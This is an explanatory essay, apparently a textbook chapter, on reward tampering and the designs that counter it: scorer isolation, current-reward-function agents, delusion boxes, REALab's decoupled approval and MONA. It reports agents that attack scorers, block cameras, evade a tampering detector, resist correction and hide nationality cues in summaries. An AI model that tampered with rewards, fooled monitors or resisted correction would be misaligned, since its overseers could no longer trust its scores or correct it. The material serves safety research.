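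Fu and colleagues say they left out required submission criteria, and that the agent attacked the scorer instead of completing the task. The omission may explain why the agent looked for another way to pass, but the attack worked because the scorer unpacked untrusted data in an unsafe format. Using a format that can hold only numbers and text, or blocking the agent's connection to the scorer, would have closed this route even with the same faulty instructions.

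The incident is weak evidence that capable agents can defeat well-built isolation, because the agent got through a badly designed connection and nobody tested it against a sound one. But it does show that moving the scorer elsewhere is not enough if the scorer still accepts what the agent sends without checking it.

However, BenchJack found no way past SWE-bench Pro's partly separated scorer outside the Python tasks. That result covers only one attacker, though, and Rajan's experiments showed how much more a stronger attacker can find. No experiment can establish that a barrier will hold against every future agent, and a proof can rule out a whole class of attacks only if its assumptions hold.

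Designers also cannot rely on monitoring to tell them whether a barrier has held. Fu and colleagues had four models review runs of the published benchmark for signs of reward hacking. Of the 2,272 runs that all four reviewed, GPT-6 Astra rated 68.3 percent at least suspicious, while Claude Opus 5 rated 15 percent that way. GPT-6 Astra put 3.2 percent of the runs in the most serious category, and the two Claude models put none there. Because the reviewers disagreed so much, a clean report from one of them would be weak evidence that no reward hacking occurred.

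Security engineers usually use several barriers, so that no single flaw exposes the score. Suppose an attack has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each of three barriers, independently of the others. One attack in 1,000 then gets through all three. If agents make 1,000 attacks, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 63 percent. With five such barriers, it falls to about 1 percent.

Real barriers are rarely independent. Three containers that share one Linux kernel may all fail because of a single flaw in it. An agent that learns from failed attempts will also improve its odds. Layers therefore help most when they work in different ways. For the cleaning robot, a designer could combine the strict parser with a separate process and have another machine replay the commands after the run. An attack that got past the parser would still have to break through the process boundary and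 corrupt the second machine. The network controls OpenAI has used since the Hugging Face incident follow a similar principle.

Everitt and colleagues are probably right that isolation cannot guarantee the score of an arbitrarily capable agent on an open-ended task, so it is worth combining isolation with designs that remove the incentive to tamper. But isolation is still useful. Thaman's simple measures prevented most of the exploits that agents were actually using and barely hindered honest work. For a task as narrow as the cleaning robot's, the designer can check nearly everything that the scorer accepts.

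Isolating the scorer does not prevent reward gaming. Suppose the cleaning robot spills dirt whenever it hits a wall, and the rule still gives one point for every tile it cleans. The robot can dirty and clean the same tile 40 times. Every command is valid, the replay produces the same result, and the isolated scorer correctly awards 40 points. To prevent this, the designer has to change the rule, for example by counting how many tiles are clean at the end.

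## The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld: removing the reason to tamper

Isolation blocks an agent's access to its scorer, but an agent that would gain from tampering still has a reason to try. Everitt and colleagues looked for designs in which the agent gains nothing by tampering, so it would leave the scorer alone even if nothing protected it. They worked through each design in a *gridworld*, a toy environment of square tiles in which the agent moves one tile at a time.

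### A scoring rule the agent can step on

The grid contains one diamond, two rocks and a goal area. The agent pushes objects by walking into them, and its task is to bring diamonds, but not rocks, to the goal area. Two of the tiles stand for the memory that holds the scoring rule. Each stores a *reward parameter*, which is either +1 or −1, and the reward at time $t$ is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

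If the agent steps on a parameter tile, that parameter changes sign. Another tile represents the user. When the agent steps on it, the user sets the parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

The episode starts with the parameters reversed, so the implemented rule rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The designer hopes the agent will pass the user, who will correct the rule, and stay off the parameter tiles. Nothing in the grid forces the agent to do either. The user stands on the direct route from the agent's starting tile, but the agent can walk round the user.

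### Two paths to the reward

To find out when an agent has a reason to tamper, Everitt and colleagues draw *causal influence diagrams*. Arrows connect the agent's actions, the state of the world and the rewards, and each arrow means that one thing can affect another. Two paths lead from the agent's first action, $A_1$, to the next reward, $R_2$:

- $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$: the agent moves an object, which changes the state and therefore the reward. This is the intended path.
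- $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$: the agent changes a reward parameter, which changes the reward even if no object moves.

An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from one of the agent's actions to a reward it is trying to raise. Without such a path, even a more intelligent agent would have no reason to influence it. A path doesn't guarantee a reason, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible. For example, an agent would have no reason to change a rule that already gave the maximum reward in every state. The method also depends on the designer drawing an arrow for every real influence, since missing one can make an unsafe design look safe.

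Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into this problem, while designing *Gödel machines*, theoretical agents that can rewrite any part of their own code. (The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that removed its checker's markers, takes its name from them.) His solution was for the agent to judge imagined futures by the rule it has when it makes the choice. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-RF optimization*, where RF stands for reward function. At time $k$, in an episode that ends at time $m$, the agent maximises

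$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t).$$

The agent might score higher if $\Theta_k$ were different, but $\Theta_k$ was set before the agent chose, so no arrow leads from the choice to it.

### One episode, three agents

There is a complication, because at the next step the agent will choose by $\Theta_{k+1}$, which may be a different rule. It might push a rock into the goal area, have its rule corrected by the user, and then push the rock out again to make room for a diamond. A designer can deal with this in two ways. A *protective* agent predicts that its later actions will follow whatever rule is then in force. An *indifferent* agent plans as if it would go on following its present rule, whatever happens to the parameters. (Everitt and colleagues call them "TI-considering" and "TI-ignoring", where TI stands for time-inconsistency.)

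Some made-up timings show how much this matters. Suppose that reward counts only once everything the agent is fetching is in the goal area. Ten steps then remain if the agent took the direct route past the user, and nine if it made any detour. Each agent picks the plan with the highest value in its own column:

| Plan | Standard agent | Protective agent | Indifferent agent | True score by the intended rule |
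|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk round the user and fetch both rocks | 18 | **18** | 18 | −18 |
| Walk past the user, then follow the corrected rule | 10 | −10 | **20** | 10 |
| Visit a parameter tile so that both parameters are +1, then follow the altered rule | **27** | 9 | 18 | −9 |

The standard agent tampers. With both parameters at +1, each of the three objects earns a point, so the agent expects 3 points a step for nine steps.

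The protective agent doesn't tamper, because tampering would make its later self fetch the diamond, which the starting rule penalises. It also avoids the user, because being corrected would make it fetch the diamond and leave the rocks. Because it protects a flawed rule, it scores −18 by the intended rule, even worse than the agent that tampered.

The indifferent agent values the direct route at 20 because it expects to fetch both rocks afterwards. This forecast is wrong, because the agent gets a new rule when it passes the user and then fetches the diamond. The mistaken forecast makes the agent correctable by leading it to value keeping its rule and losing it equally.

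However, the indifferent agent accepts correction only because the user happens to be in its way. It would not detour to be corrected, and if a parameter tile lay on its shortest route, it would step on that too and spoil its own rule. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the rule from accidents or to let the user change it. Designers often get the first version of a rule wrong, so an indifferent agent will usually be safer.

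### What the argument assumes

Everitt and colleagues need three assumptions to prove that a protective agent's only reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it. They need only two of these to prove that an indifferent agent has no reason to influence its reward function.

Both proofs assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or programs can read the function, the agent may have a reason to change it, for example to convince a rival that it will cooperate.

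The proof for the protective agent also assumes that the reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. Without this assumption, the agent might alter its rule because the user's reaction could reveal something useful. An indifferent agent does not need the assumption if it also plans as though its later self will not look at the parameters.

Finally, both proofs assume that the rule scores states of the world, not future versions of itself. A rule that gave a point for every step when the rock parameter was −1 would give the agent a direct reason to step on that tile. A designer could unintentionally break this assumption by adding a penalty for changing the rule.

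Real systems may not fully meet these conditions. For instance, a scoring file that several other programs read is not private. Everitt and colleagues suggest judging case by case how much a violation matters, which is sensible but less certain than the proofs.

### What happened when they trained the agents

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report an experiment on a variant of the gridworld. The variant borrows an idea from the puzzle game Baba Is You, in which the player can push around the words on the board that set the rules. The starting rule correctly rewarded diamonds, but there were more rocks than diamonds, so an agent could get more reward by pushing the reward word until rocks counted instead.

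The standard agent quickly learned to do this, while the current-function agent left the word alone. The current-function agent was much better at collecting diamonds, though a designer who looked only at the rewards would have preferred the standard agent.

The current-function agent learned two separate estimates, one of how many rocks its actions would bring to the goal area and one of how many diamonds. It acted on whichever the current rule called for, without planning ahead by imagining futures. Because it was indifferent to changes in the rule, it could push the reward word by accident and switch to collecting rocks.

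The result shows that the idea can work in a trained agent as well as in theory. But the starting rule was right, so the experiment did not test whether the agent would accept a correction. The researchers also told the agent how to read the rule and chose the two quantities it should estimate. They expected most algorithms that plan with a model of the world to be fairly easy to convert, and algorithms without one to be harder.

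### Would an agent change its own goals?

Stephen Omohundro anticipated the protective agent's behaviour in 2008, when he argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still pursues them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out when this argument holds.

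One example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that replaces the agent's utility function. The agent could install one that returns 1, the maximum, whatever happens on the board. This is a simple case of an exposed internal function. Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it values the future.

Suppose each move counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. The agent expects honest play to earn 0.6 a move on average. After installing the new function, it would have no reason to play well and would earn 0.1 a move as measured by the old function.

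- A *hedonistic* agent values each future moment by the utility function it will have then. Changing the function is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ and honest play is worth 6, so it makes the change.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present function but doesn't realise that the change would affect how it plays. It values both options at 6 and might choose either.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present function and foresees the change in its play. It can still make a good move now, worth 0.6, but all later moves together are worth only 0.9. The total of 1.5 is well below 6, so it leaves the function alone.

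Omohundro's argument therefore applies only to realistic agents, which correspond to the protective agent in the gridworld. Everitt and colleagues proved that every optimal realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) had proved the weaker result that at least one optimal way of behaving leaves the utility function unchanged.

A realistic agent doesn't need a penalty for modifying itself, which is useful because it would be hard to write a penalty that still allowed helpful changes, such as faster code. But the agent will resist if its designers try to correct a mistaken utility function. If they built it to refine its goals over time, it has a reason to modify itself to stop learning.

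The 2016 paper treats the ignorant agent as faulty because it is indifferent to whether it damages itself. By 2021, Everitt and his colleagues were recommending much the same indifference as a way to keep an agent open to correction.

### Learning a rule the agent cannot influence

A protective agent resists correction, and an indifferent one doesn't seek it. An agent can do better if it treats the right rule as something to find out. In *uninfluenceable learning*, the agent's actions don't change which rule it expects to learn. They can affect how soon it learns the rule, but the agent can't use them to make the rule easier to satisfy.

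One version is direct learning, in which the agent tries to maximise the intended reward, $R(S; \Theta_*)$, and treats what the user does as evidence about $\Theta_*$. Suppose it thinks the user is equally likely to want only diamonds or only rocks, with a reward of −1 for each unwanted object. If it fetches both rocks without asking, it expects $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times (-2) = 0$ per step, and fetching the diamond also averages 0. If it visits the user first, it will fetch the right objects and expects $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5$. It therefore visits the user even if this takes a detour. Stepping on a parameter tile gains it nothing, because the tile does not affect what the user wants.

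The agent can't easily use the user's behaviour as evidence of the intended rule. It never observes that rule, so it cannot learn from experience how the two are related. The designer has to specify the relationship, and a mistake could lead the agent to dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Giving the agent a reason to gather information can also be harmful. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about their preferences.

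Another version doesn't require designers to specify how evidence works. The agent maximises the rule that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. In the gridworld, this policy could be going to the user and staying there. The agent predicts that the user would then have set the rule to reward diamonds, so it fetches diamonds. But it may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it in the imagined case. Both versions can also require a lot of computation.

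As a precaution, a designer can make the agent indifferent to changes in the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace that process with one that returns the current rule, and the agent has no reason to resist.

### An agent that falsifies what it sees

None of this stops input tampering. In another version of the gridworld, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view by stepping on a certain tile, as if it had taped a picture to its camera. It earns the most by filling all four tiles of its view with fakes and then going to the goal area. A current-function agent would do the same, because its current reward function already rewards the false view.

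Ring and Orseau had described the general problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* in 2011. They imagined a *delusion box*, a mechanism between the world and the agent's senses that the agent can program to turn any observation into any other. They considered which kinds of ideal agent would use it.

An agent that maximises reward would. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and let $\bar{r}$ be the average reward it expects without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Trying the box is worth at least $P \times 1$. Not trying it is worth at most $P\bar{r} + (1 - P)$, which generously assumes perfect rewards if there is no box. The agent will certainly use the box once

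$$P > P\bar{r} + 1 - P, \quad \text{that is,} \quad P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}.$$

If honest work earns 0.6 on average, the agent needs to be about 71 percent sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, it needs to be about 91 percent sure. The agent can become as sure as it needs to be by exploring.

An agent whose goal is defined by its observations would use the box to produce those observations. One that tries to predict its observations would use the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would not keep using the box, because observations it makes up teach it little about the world. That aim is too specialised to help a designer who needs diamonds.

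In principle, a scorer could avoid rewarding deluded agents by checking the whole history of their actions and observations. In the gridworld, it could reward only an agent that took one step up, walked right and then stopped. But this requires the designer to know the right moves already, in which case they could program the agent to make them.

Hibbard proposed computing utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. In his main example, the agent earns 1 whenever it correctly names the value of a hidden yes-or-no variable. If it believes the answer is "yes" with probability $p$, the expected utility of its best guess is the larger of $p$ and $1 - p$. While the agent observes the real world, it can keep $p$ close to 0 or 1. If it feeds itself false observations, it misses the unpredictable changes that occur in 1 percent of steps, and its guesses gradually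 become little better than a coin toss. The agent can foresee this, so it doesn't use the delusion box.

That example rewards the agent for knowing something, which makes delusion look especially bad for the agent. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, a companion to the 2016 paper on self-modification, shows more generally that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the underlying state of the world, and not on how the agent has altered its senses. If such an agent tapes a picture of a diamond to its camera, it does not come to believe there is another diamond, because its model of the world includes the picture.

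Everitt and colleagues call this *belief-based reward* and add some conditions. The scoring rule must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can game it by entering belief states that the rule misinterprets. The representation of those beliefs must also keep the same meaning. If a model represents 90 percent confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) but a retrained model represents it as (0.1, 0.9), a rule written for the first would reward the opposite behaviour. Finally, the agent's observations must sometimes reveal progress on the task. These conditions are manageable in a gridworld, but identifying a large neural network's belief about whether a program works is much harder.

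People can also be part of the scorer, and an agent could raise its score by changing those people. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, proposes comparing how people would rate the same events before and after the agent acts. If people would have rated the events 0.4 before the action and 0.7 after it, the increase comes from a change in the people, and the action gets a value of 0. The agent learns from its past actions which future ones to avoid, so it could fail to avoid a new kind of manipulation. Hibbard concedes that it is hard to imagine a proof that this won't happen, and expects designers to rely on statistical confidence.

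### A bug in the rule that the agent protects

Current-function optimisation removes the reason to change $\Theta_k$, but the agent still needs software to score the outcomes it considers. Suppose a bug makes that software return 999,999 when it receives the description of one unusual outcome. A planner that compares thousands of outcomes and picks the highest value will pick that one, then try to bring it about. It follows its present rule as implemented, without changing anything. While planning, the agent passes the outcome's description to its own scoring function as an unchecked argument, and an agent that is better at searching for high-scoring plans is also more likely to find bugs of this kind.

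The agent has a reason to fix the bug if it thinks of the general danger before its search reaches the faulty outcome. Suppose it considers a future in which an arithmetic error leads it to leave the diamond where it is. That description doesn't trigger the bug, so its scoring function correctly gives the future a low value, and the agent would want to check its own calculations. Once the search has reached the faulty outcome, however, that outcome is the best one by the agent's present rule, and an agent that protects its rule would resist a repair. Greater intelligence speeds up both the search and the recognition of the danger, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will think of the danger first.

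Designers should therefore add the checks themselves. In the gridworld, no combination of objects and parameters can earn more than 3 in a step, so a higher value must be an error. A second, independently written version of the rule could catch some smaller errors. These checks help, but a rule may also be wrong in ways that no check will catch. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their designs do not explain how to specify a good reward function.

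### Telling the reward from what it stands for

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes a problem for agents that must infer their goal from the rewards they receive. The designer sends a high reward to signal that something in the world is satisfactory. But the agent may conclude that the designer was satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this. The agent would then have a reason to take control of the reward.

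Suppose an agent gets a reward whenever a diamond reaches the goal area. Its experience is fully explained by either "the user values diamonds" or "the user values a high reading from the scorer." If the agent later interferes with the scorer and gets a high reading with no diamond in the goal area, the second explanation still fits. The first also fits if the agent accepts that the reading was false, but the reading alone doesn't require that conclusion.

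This is a strong objection to designs that infer the goal from rewards alone. It is weaker against the current-function agent in the gridworld, which can read a rule about rocks and diamonds instead of guessing what its rewards mean. But people can rarely write such a rule for a complicated task. If they train a scorer on human feedback instead, the same ambiguity can arise in training, and the agent will then maximise a rule that scores the signal instead of the goal.

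Direct learning can avoid the problem if the designer's assumptions about evidence rule out the wrong explanation from the start. The agent's safety then depends on those assumptions, since observation cannot correct them. Cohen and colleagues discuss several other remedies, such as making the agent care only about the near future, as BoMAI does, or having it imitate people, but they have concerns about all of them. Their argument shows that an idealised agent may draw the wrong conclusion, but it does not measure how often real systems would.

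### Do trained networks pursue reward at all?

The gridworld analysis assumes an agent that maximises a stated objective. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such agents. In training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. When a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the robot has probably just been processing information about rubbish. Training therefore strengthens its tendency to put rubbish away, but doesn't automatically create a desire for button presses.

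Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects equally for anything that reliably accompanies it. If the goal in every training task is the only red object, training equally favours an agent that seeks red objects and one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution did not produce people whose main aim is to pass on their genes, even though it selected for doing so.

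Turner adds that a robot that cares about rubbish would not press its own button, because it could predict that doing so would make it stop putting rubbish away. The protective agent reasons the same way, except that it reads its goal from a tile instead of learning it in training.

If Turner is right, tampering may be less of a danger than the standard agent suggests. But an agent can tamper without a reward-seeking motive. The cleaning robot overwrote its score by accident, and training then reinforced the behavior. Turner accepts that an early press of the button could have the same effect and recommends isolation at least at first, keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand the consequences of pressing it.

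The evidence from language models is mixed. In Anthropic's 2024 study, the model rarely edited its reward, which fits Turner's view fairly well. Two other results fit less well. In one experiment, o3 favoured whatever it believed the grader would reward, and a later Anthropic model would tamper with its own reward function. Language models have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so training may strengthen their existing reasoning about the grader. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not yet analysed that case. In 2023 he added that the essay concerned only methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly from its rewards, without a model that predicts what will happen. Such methods might still produce a network that learns to predict and plan internally.

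Turner's argument also weakens the case for the proposed fix. If training on a reward doesn't ensure that an agent pursues that reward, then training on $\sum R(S_t; \Theta_k)$ doesn't ensure that it pursues that sum. The guarantee holds for a planner whose designer writes the objective into its code. The gridworld researchers came close to this by building the current rule into how the agent chooses between rocks and diamonds. A language model that learns to write code has no such built-in rule, so its designer would have to test whether it tampers with the scorer.

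## REALab: training on feedback the agent's action cannot affect

Testing whether a trained agent would tamper with its scorer requires an environment where tampering is possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning experiments don't provide one, because the simulator computes the reward in code that the agent's actions cannot affect and passes it directly to the training procedure. The agent's behaviour in such a simulator therefore doesn't show whether it would tamper if it could.

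In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) trace this gap to the standard theory's assumption that the agent always receives exactly the reward the designer meant to send. Experimenters also tend to train and evaluate an agent with the same reward signal, so if the agent found a way to tamper with it, the inflated reward would look like success.

### A reward stored in two blocks

REALab, a platform for simulated 3D worlds built at the AI company DeepMind, has no protected channel for rewards. It stores them in objects in the same room as the agent. In the main version, two blocks form a *register*, whose value is the distance between them along one axis. At each step, a program writes the reward by moving one block, and the training procedure then reads the distance. The agent can push, carry or throw either block.

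Suppose the base block starts at position 0. To write a reward of 1, the program puts the other block at position 1. If the agent has pushed the base block back to −20, the training procedure reads 21. The program keeps measuring from the base block's original position, so every later reward is also 20 too high. Moving the other block affects the reading only until the next step, when the program repositions it.

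The simulator calculates the true score from its internal state and never gives that score to the agent. The researchers can also compare each number the program wrote with the number the training procedure read. A large difference shows that something distorted the feedback, but the agent may have knocked a block over by accident and gained nothing. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend also looking at the true score and comparing each agent with a baseline.

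Two blocks are a crude model of a scorer. Kumar and colleagues mean them to represent even people whose ratings an agent can influence. That comparison is loose because a person may notice the agent trying to influence them.

### Scoring an action the agent did not take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) used REALab to test a training method they had designed for feedback that an agent can distort. The method replaces reward with *approval*, a supervisor's score for how good an action is in the current situation, including its likely later effects. Because the score already includes those effects, the training procedure can treat each step separately.

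Approval alone does not stop tampering. If the agent pushes a block, it receives the distorted number as its score for that push, and training makes it more likely to push the block again. A supervisor could prevent this by scoring every action before the agent takes it, but the agent would then have to wait at every step.

In *decoupled approval*, the agent picks two actions at each step, independently and with the same probabilities. It carries out one of them, $a$, and the supervisor scores the other, $k$. Training then changes only how likely the agent is to choose $k$. (Everitt and colleagues had proposed a more extreme separation in 2017, with feedback about a randomly chosen situation instead of the current one.)

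Let $\pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ be the probability that an agent with parameters $\theta$ picks $k$ in situation $s$, and let $\delta(s,k)$ be the supervisor's true approval. Suppose the executed action adds a distortion $c_a$ to the score, whichever action the supervisor is judging. A *policy-gradient* method, which adjusts the agent's probabilities directly, changes $\theta$ in proportion to

$$\bigl(\delta(s,k) + c_a\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s).$$

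The last factor is the direction in which $\theta$ must move to make $k$ more likely. Since the agent picked $a$ and $k$ independently, the distortion's average contribution is a product of two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[c_a]\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\bigr].$$

The average on the right is always zero:

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

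The probabilities of an agent's possible actions add up to 1, so training cannot make every action more likely. If a distortion raises every action's score equally, its effects cancel out, and differences in true approval determine which way the agent changes on average.

Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. The supervisor gives 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score arrives. Suppose the agent currently picks each action half the time, and a single parameter controls the log-odds of tampering. The gradient is then +0.5 when the supervisor scores tampering and −0.5 when the supervisor scores work:

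| Action carried out | Action scored | Score received | Push towards tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | −0.5 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 | −5.5 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 | +5.0 |

The four combinations are equally likely, so the average push is −0.25, the same as with no distortion. If the supervisor always scored the action the agent carried out, only the combinations in the top and bottom rows could occur. The average push would then be +2.25, and training would teach the agent to tamper.

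Individual pushes are much larger than their average, so distortion still makes learning noisier. Uesato and colleagues ran this example 100 times from random starting points. The agent favoured working on more than 80 percent of steps in 95 percent of runs with decoupling and in none without it. In the decoupled runs that failed, the agent started out so inclined to tamper that it hardly ever tried working.

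Choosing the two actions separately was not enough for *Q-learning*, a method that estimates each action's value and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. When the agent mostly tampers, it also mostly asks about tampering, so inflated scores build up in its estimate for tampering even though neither choice affects the other. The researchers corrected for this by making larger updates for actions the agent rarely asks about. The agent then favoured working in 98 percent of runs, compared with 15 percent without the correction. The problem is easy to miss on paper because the feedback and the separation of the two actions are the same in both versions.

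### When the distortion depends on the question

The cancellation fails if an action distorts some answers more than others. Uesato and colleagues call the worst case a "self-aggrandizing" action, which raises the score only when the supervisor is judging that same action. Suppose tampering adds 10 points only when the supervisor scores tampering. When the agent tampers and the supervisor scores work, the score is 1 instead of 11, and the push is −0.5 instead of −5.5. The average push becomes +1, so training strengthens tampering despite the decoupling.

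The result depends on how often the agent already tampers. If it does so with probability $p$, the average push in this example is

$$p(1-p)(10p - 1),$$

which is negative as long as $p$ is below 0.1. An agent that rarely tampers will almost never do so at the moment when the supervisor happens to be judging tampering, so it seldom collects the bonus. Training can then still remove the habit. Without decoupling, the same bonus would strengthen tampering at any starting rate. Uesato and colleagues suspect that they could prove a general guarantee of this kind, but they had not done so.

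The cleaning robot's line of text replaced its reward with 1,000 instead of adding to it. If a supervisor's scores went into the same variable, decoupled training would credit the 1,000 to whichever line the supervisor was judging, so overwriting would gain nothing on average. But each overwrite would erase the supervisor's score. If the line permanently fixed the variable at 1,000, the robot would have no feedback to learn from under any training method.

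### Apples, registers and a detector

In the main REALab experiment, agents collected apples. Small apples in a large room were worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. Agents could unlock the door by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ended the episode, so the best plan was to gather the small ones before unlocking the door.

Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the number in the register ever differed by more than 10 from the number the program had written:

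| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Reward read from the blocks, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning, approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
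| Reward delivered directly, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the bottom row had no reason to touch the blocks, so its 6 percent is roughly the rate of accidental tampering. With policy gradients, decoupled approval reduced tampering to the same level.

Judging each step separately produced most of the improvement. With policy gradients, that change alone cut tampering from 78 percent to 18 percent. The standard agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. An agent trained on approval of its own actions gathered apples until its route happened to pass a register, then picked up the blocks. It had no reason to detour for them, because it would have received nothing for the steps on the way.

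Decoupling cut the remaining tampering from 18 to 6 percent. Each figure averages only two training runs, but the rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs, so the drop is probably real. The small gain in true score, from 13.4 to 13.7, could be chance. The proof assumes that a distortion affects every question equally. REALab's blocks do not strictly meet this condition, so the experiment is evidence that the method tolerates some violation of it.

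The penalty for detected tampering failed because the agent learned to evade the detector. The researchers trained a neural network to recognise tampering, and it caught every episode of tampering by an agent it had not seen before. They then trained a new agent with a penalty whenever the network detected tampering. This agent learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46 percent of episodes. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a finished agent, though an agent that learned to evade it in training would pass that check too.

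Decoupling made no visible difference on another task, in which agents collected good objects and avoided bad ones. The supervisor in that task penalised tampering, and all the approval-trained agents tampered in only 1 to 3 percent of episodes. Decoupling therefore matters most when the supervisor cannot recognise tampering, as in the apple experiment.

In both tasks, the supervisor was a neural network that had learned from the true rewards, and training took about 100 million steps. People could not score nearly that many actions. They may also find decoupled questions harder to answer, because they must judge actions without ever seeing the results.

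### MONA: no credit from later steps

Some tampering requires an agent to prepare, for example by disabling a sensor several steps before it collects an undeserved reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method aimed at such plans, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. At step $i$, MONA instead favours the action with the highest value of

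$$r^I_i + r^A_i,$$

the immediate reward plus an overseer's approval. The overseer estimates how useful the action will be later but does not wait to see what happens. If disabling a sensor makes a later reward possible, none of that reward flows back to the step that disabled it. The agent can still learn a long plan, provided that the overseer can see the point of each step.

The researchers tested this in a gridworld called Camera Dropbox. The agent's task is to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. Each box earns 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. If the agent blocks the camera with a box, it can put both boxes in the hole. This is input tampering, because the blocked camera falsely indicates that the task is unfinished.

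If, for illustration, an honest route took 6 steps and a blocking route took 16, the honest route would earn 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 and the blocking route 2 − 0.16 = 1.84. Under the intended rule, the extra box subtracts a point, so the blocking route is worth −0.16. An ordinary agent learns to block the camera because the extra point outweighs the extra steps. Under MONA, pushing a box in front of the camera earns no immediate point and little approval, so training does not favour it.

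The agents behaved as predicted. MONA agents with accurate approval learned to push in one box, and agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and it unlearned the habit. This shows that MONA does more than keep a new agent from discovering the trick.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) is a partial replication. In the neural-network version of the test, the ordinary agents finished with a blocking rate of 91.5 percent and the MONA agents with 0.0 percent, while 99.9 percent of the MONA agents' episodes went as intended. Heath took these figures from data the original team had released, not from a new training run, so they confirm only the analysis.

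Heath also replaced the ideal overseer with a simple model trained on examples. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did what the designer intended in only 11.9 percent of episodes. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails this often has little opportunity to cheat, so the pilot does not show whether MONA stays safe with an imperfect overseer and enough training.

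### What approval can and cannot replace

MONA's overseer has to predict whether an action is useful, because approval based on results can bring the cheating back. Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a language model that summarised loan applications and then decided each one from its own summary. The model was supposed to ignore nationality, but in the invented data nationality always predicted the answer that earned the reward. Under ordinary training, but not under MONA, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, which a monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not catch.

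The researchers then based the approval of each summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from it. The hidden signal returned, because a summary that leaked nationality led the copy to make the rewarded decision. When an overseer approves whatever turns out to score well, the approval still trains the agent on later rewards.

This restriction can keep an agent from learning good moves that its overseer doesn't recognise. When the Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, experts at first took one of its best moves for a mistake. An overseer would probably not have approved that move, so a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn it. A MONA agent can still learn steps its overseer would not have thought of, because people can often recognise a good step when they see it. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that, if training works perfectly and approval reflects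 how well an expert could continue from each step, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. But it will generally earn less than an agent free to pursue any plan that scores well.

Less accurate approval made this trade-off harder in Camera Dropbox. With noisy approval, an agent had to plan more steps ahead to do the task reliably, but planning too far ahead made blocking the camera worthwhile. Even with a lot of noise, the agent still did the task without cheating over a range of planning lengths. A designer who does not know how many steps the shortest cheat takes would have to guess where that range ends.

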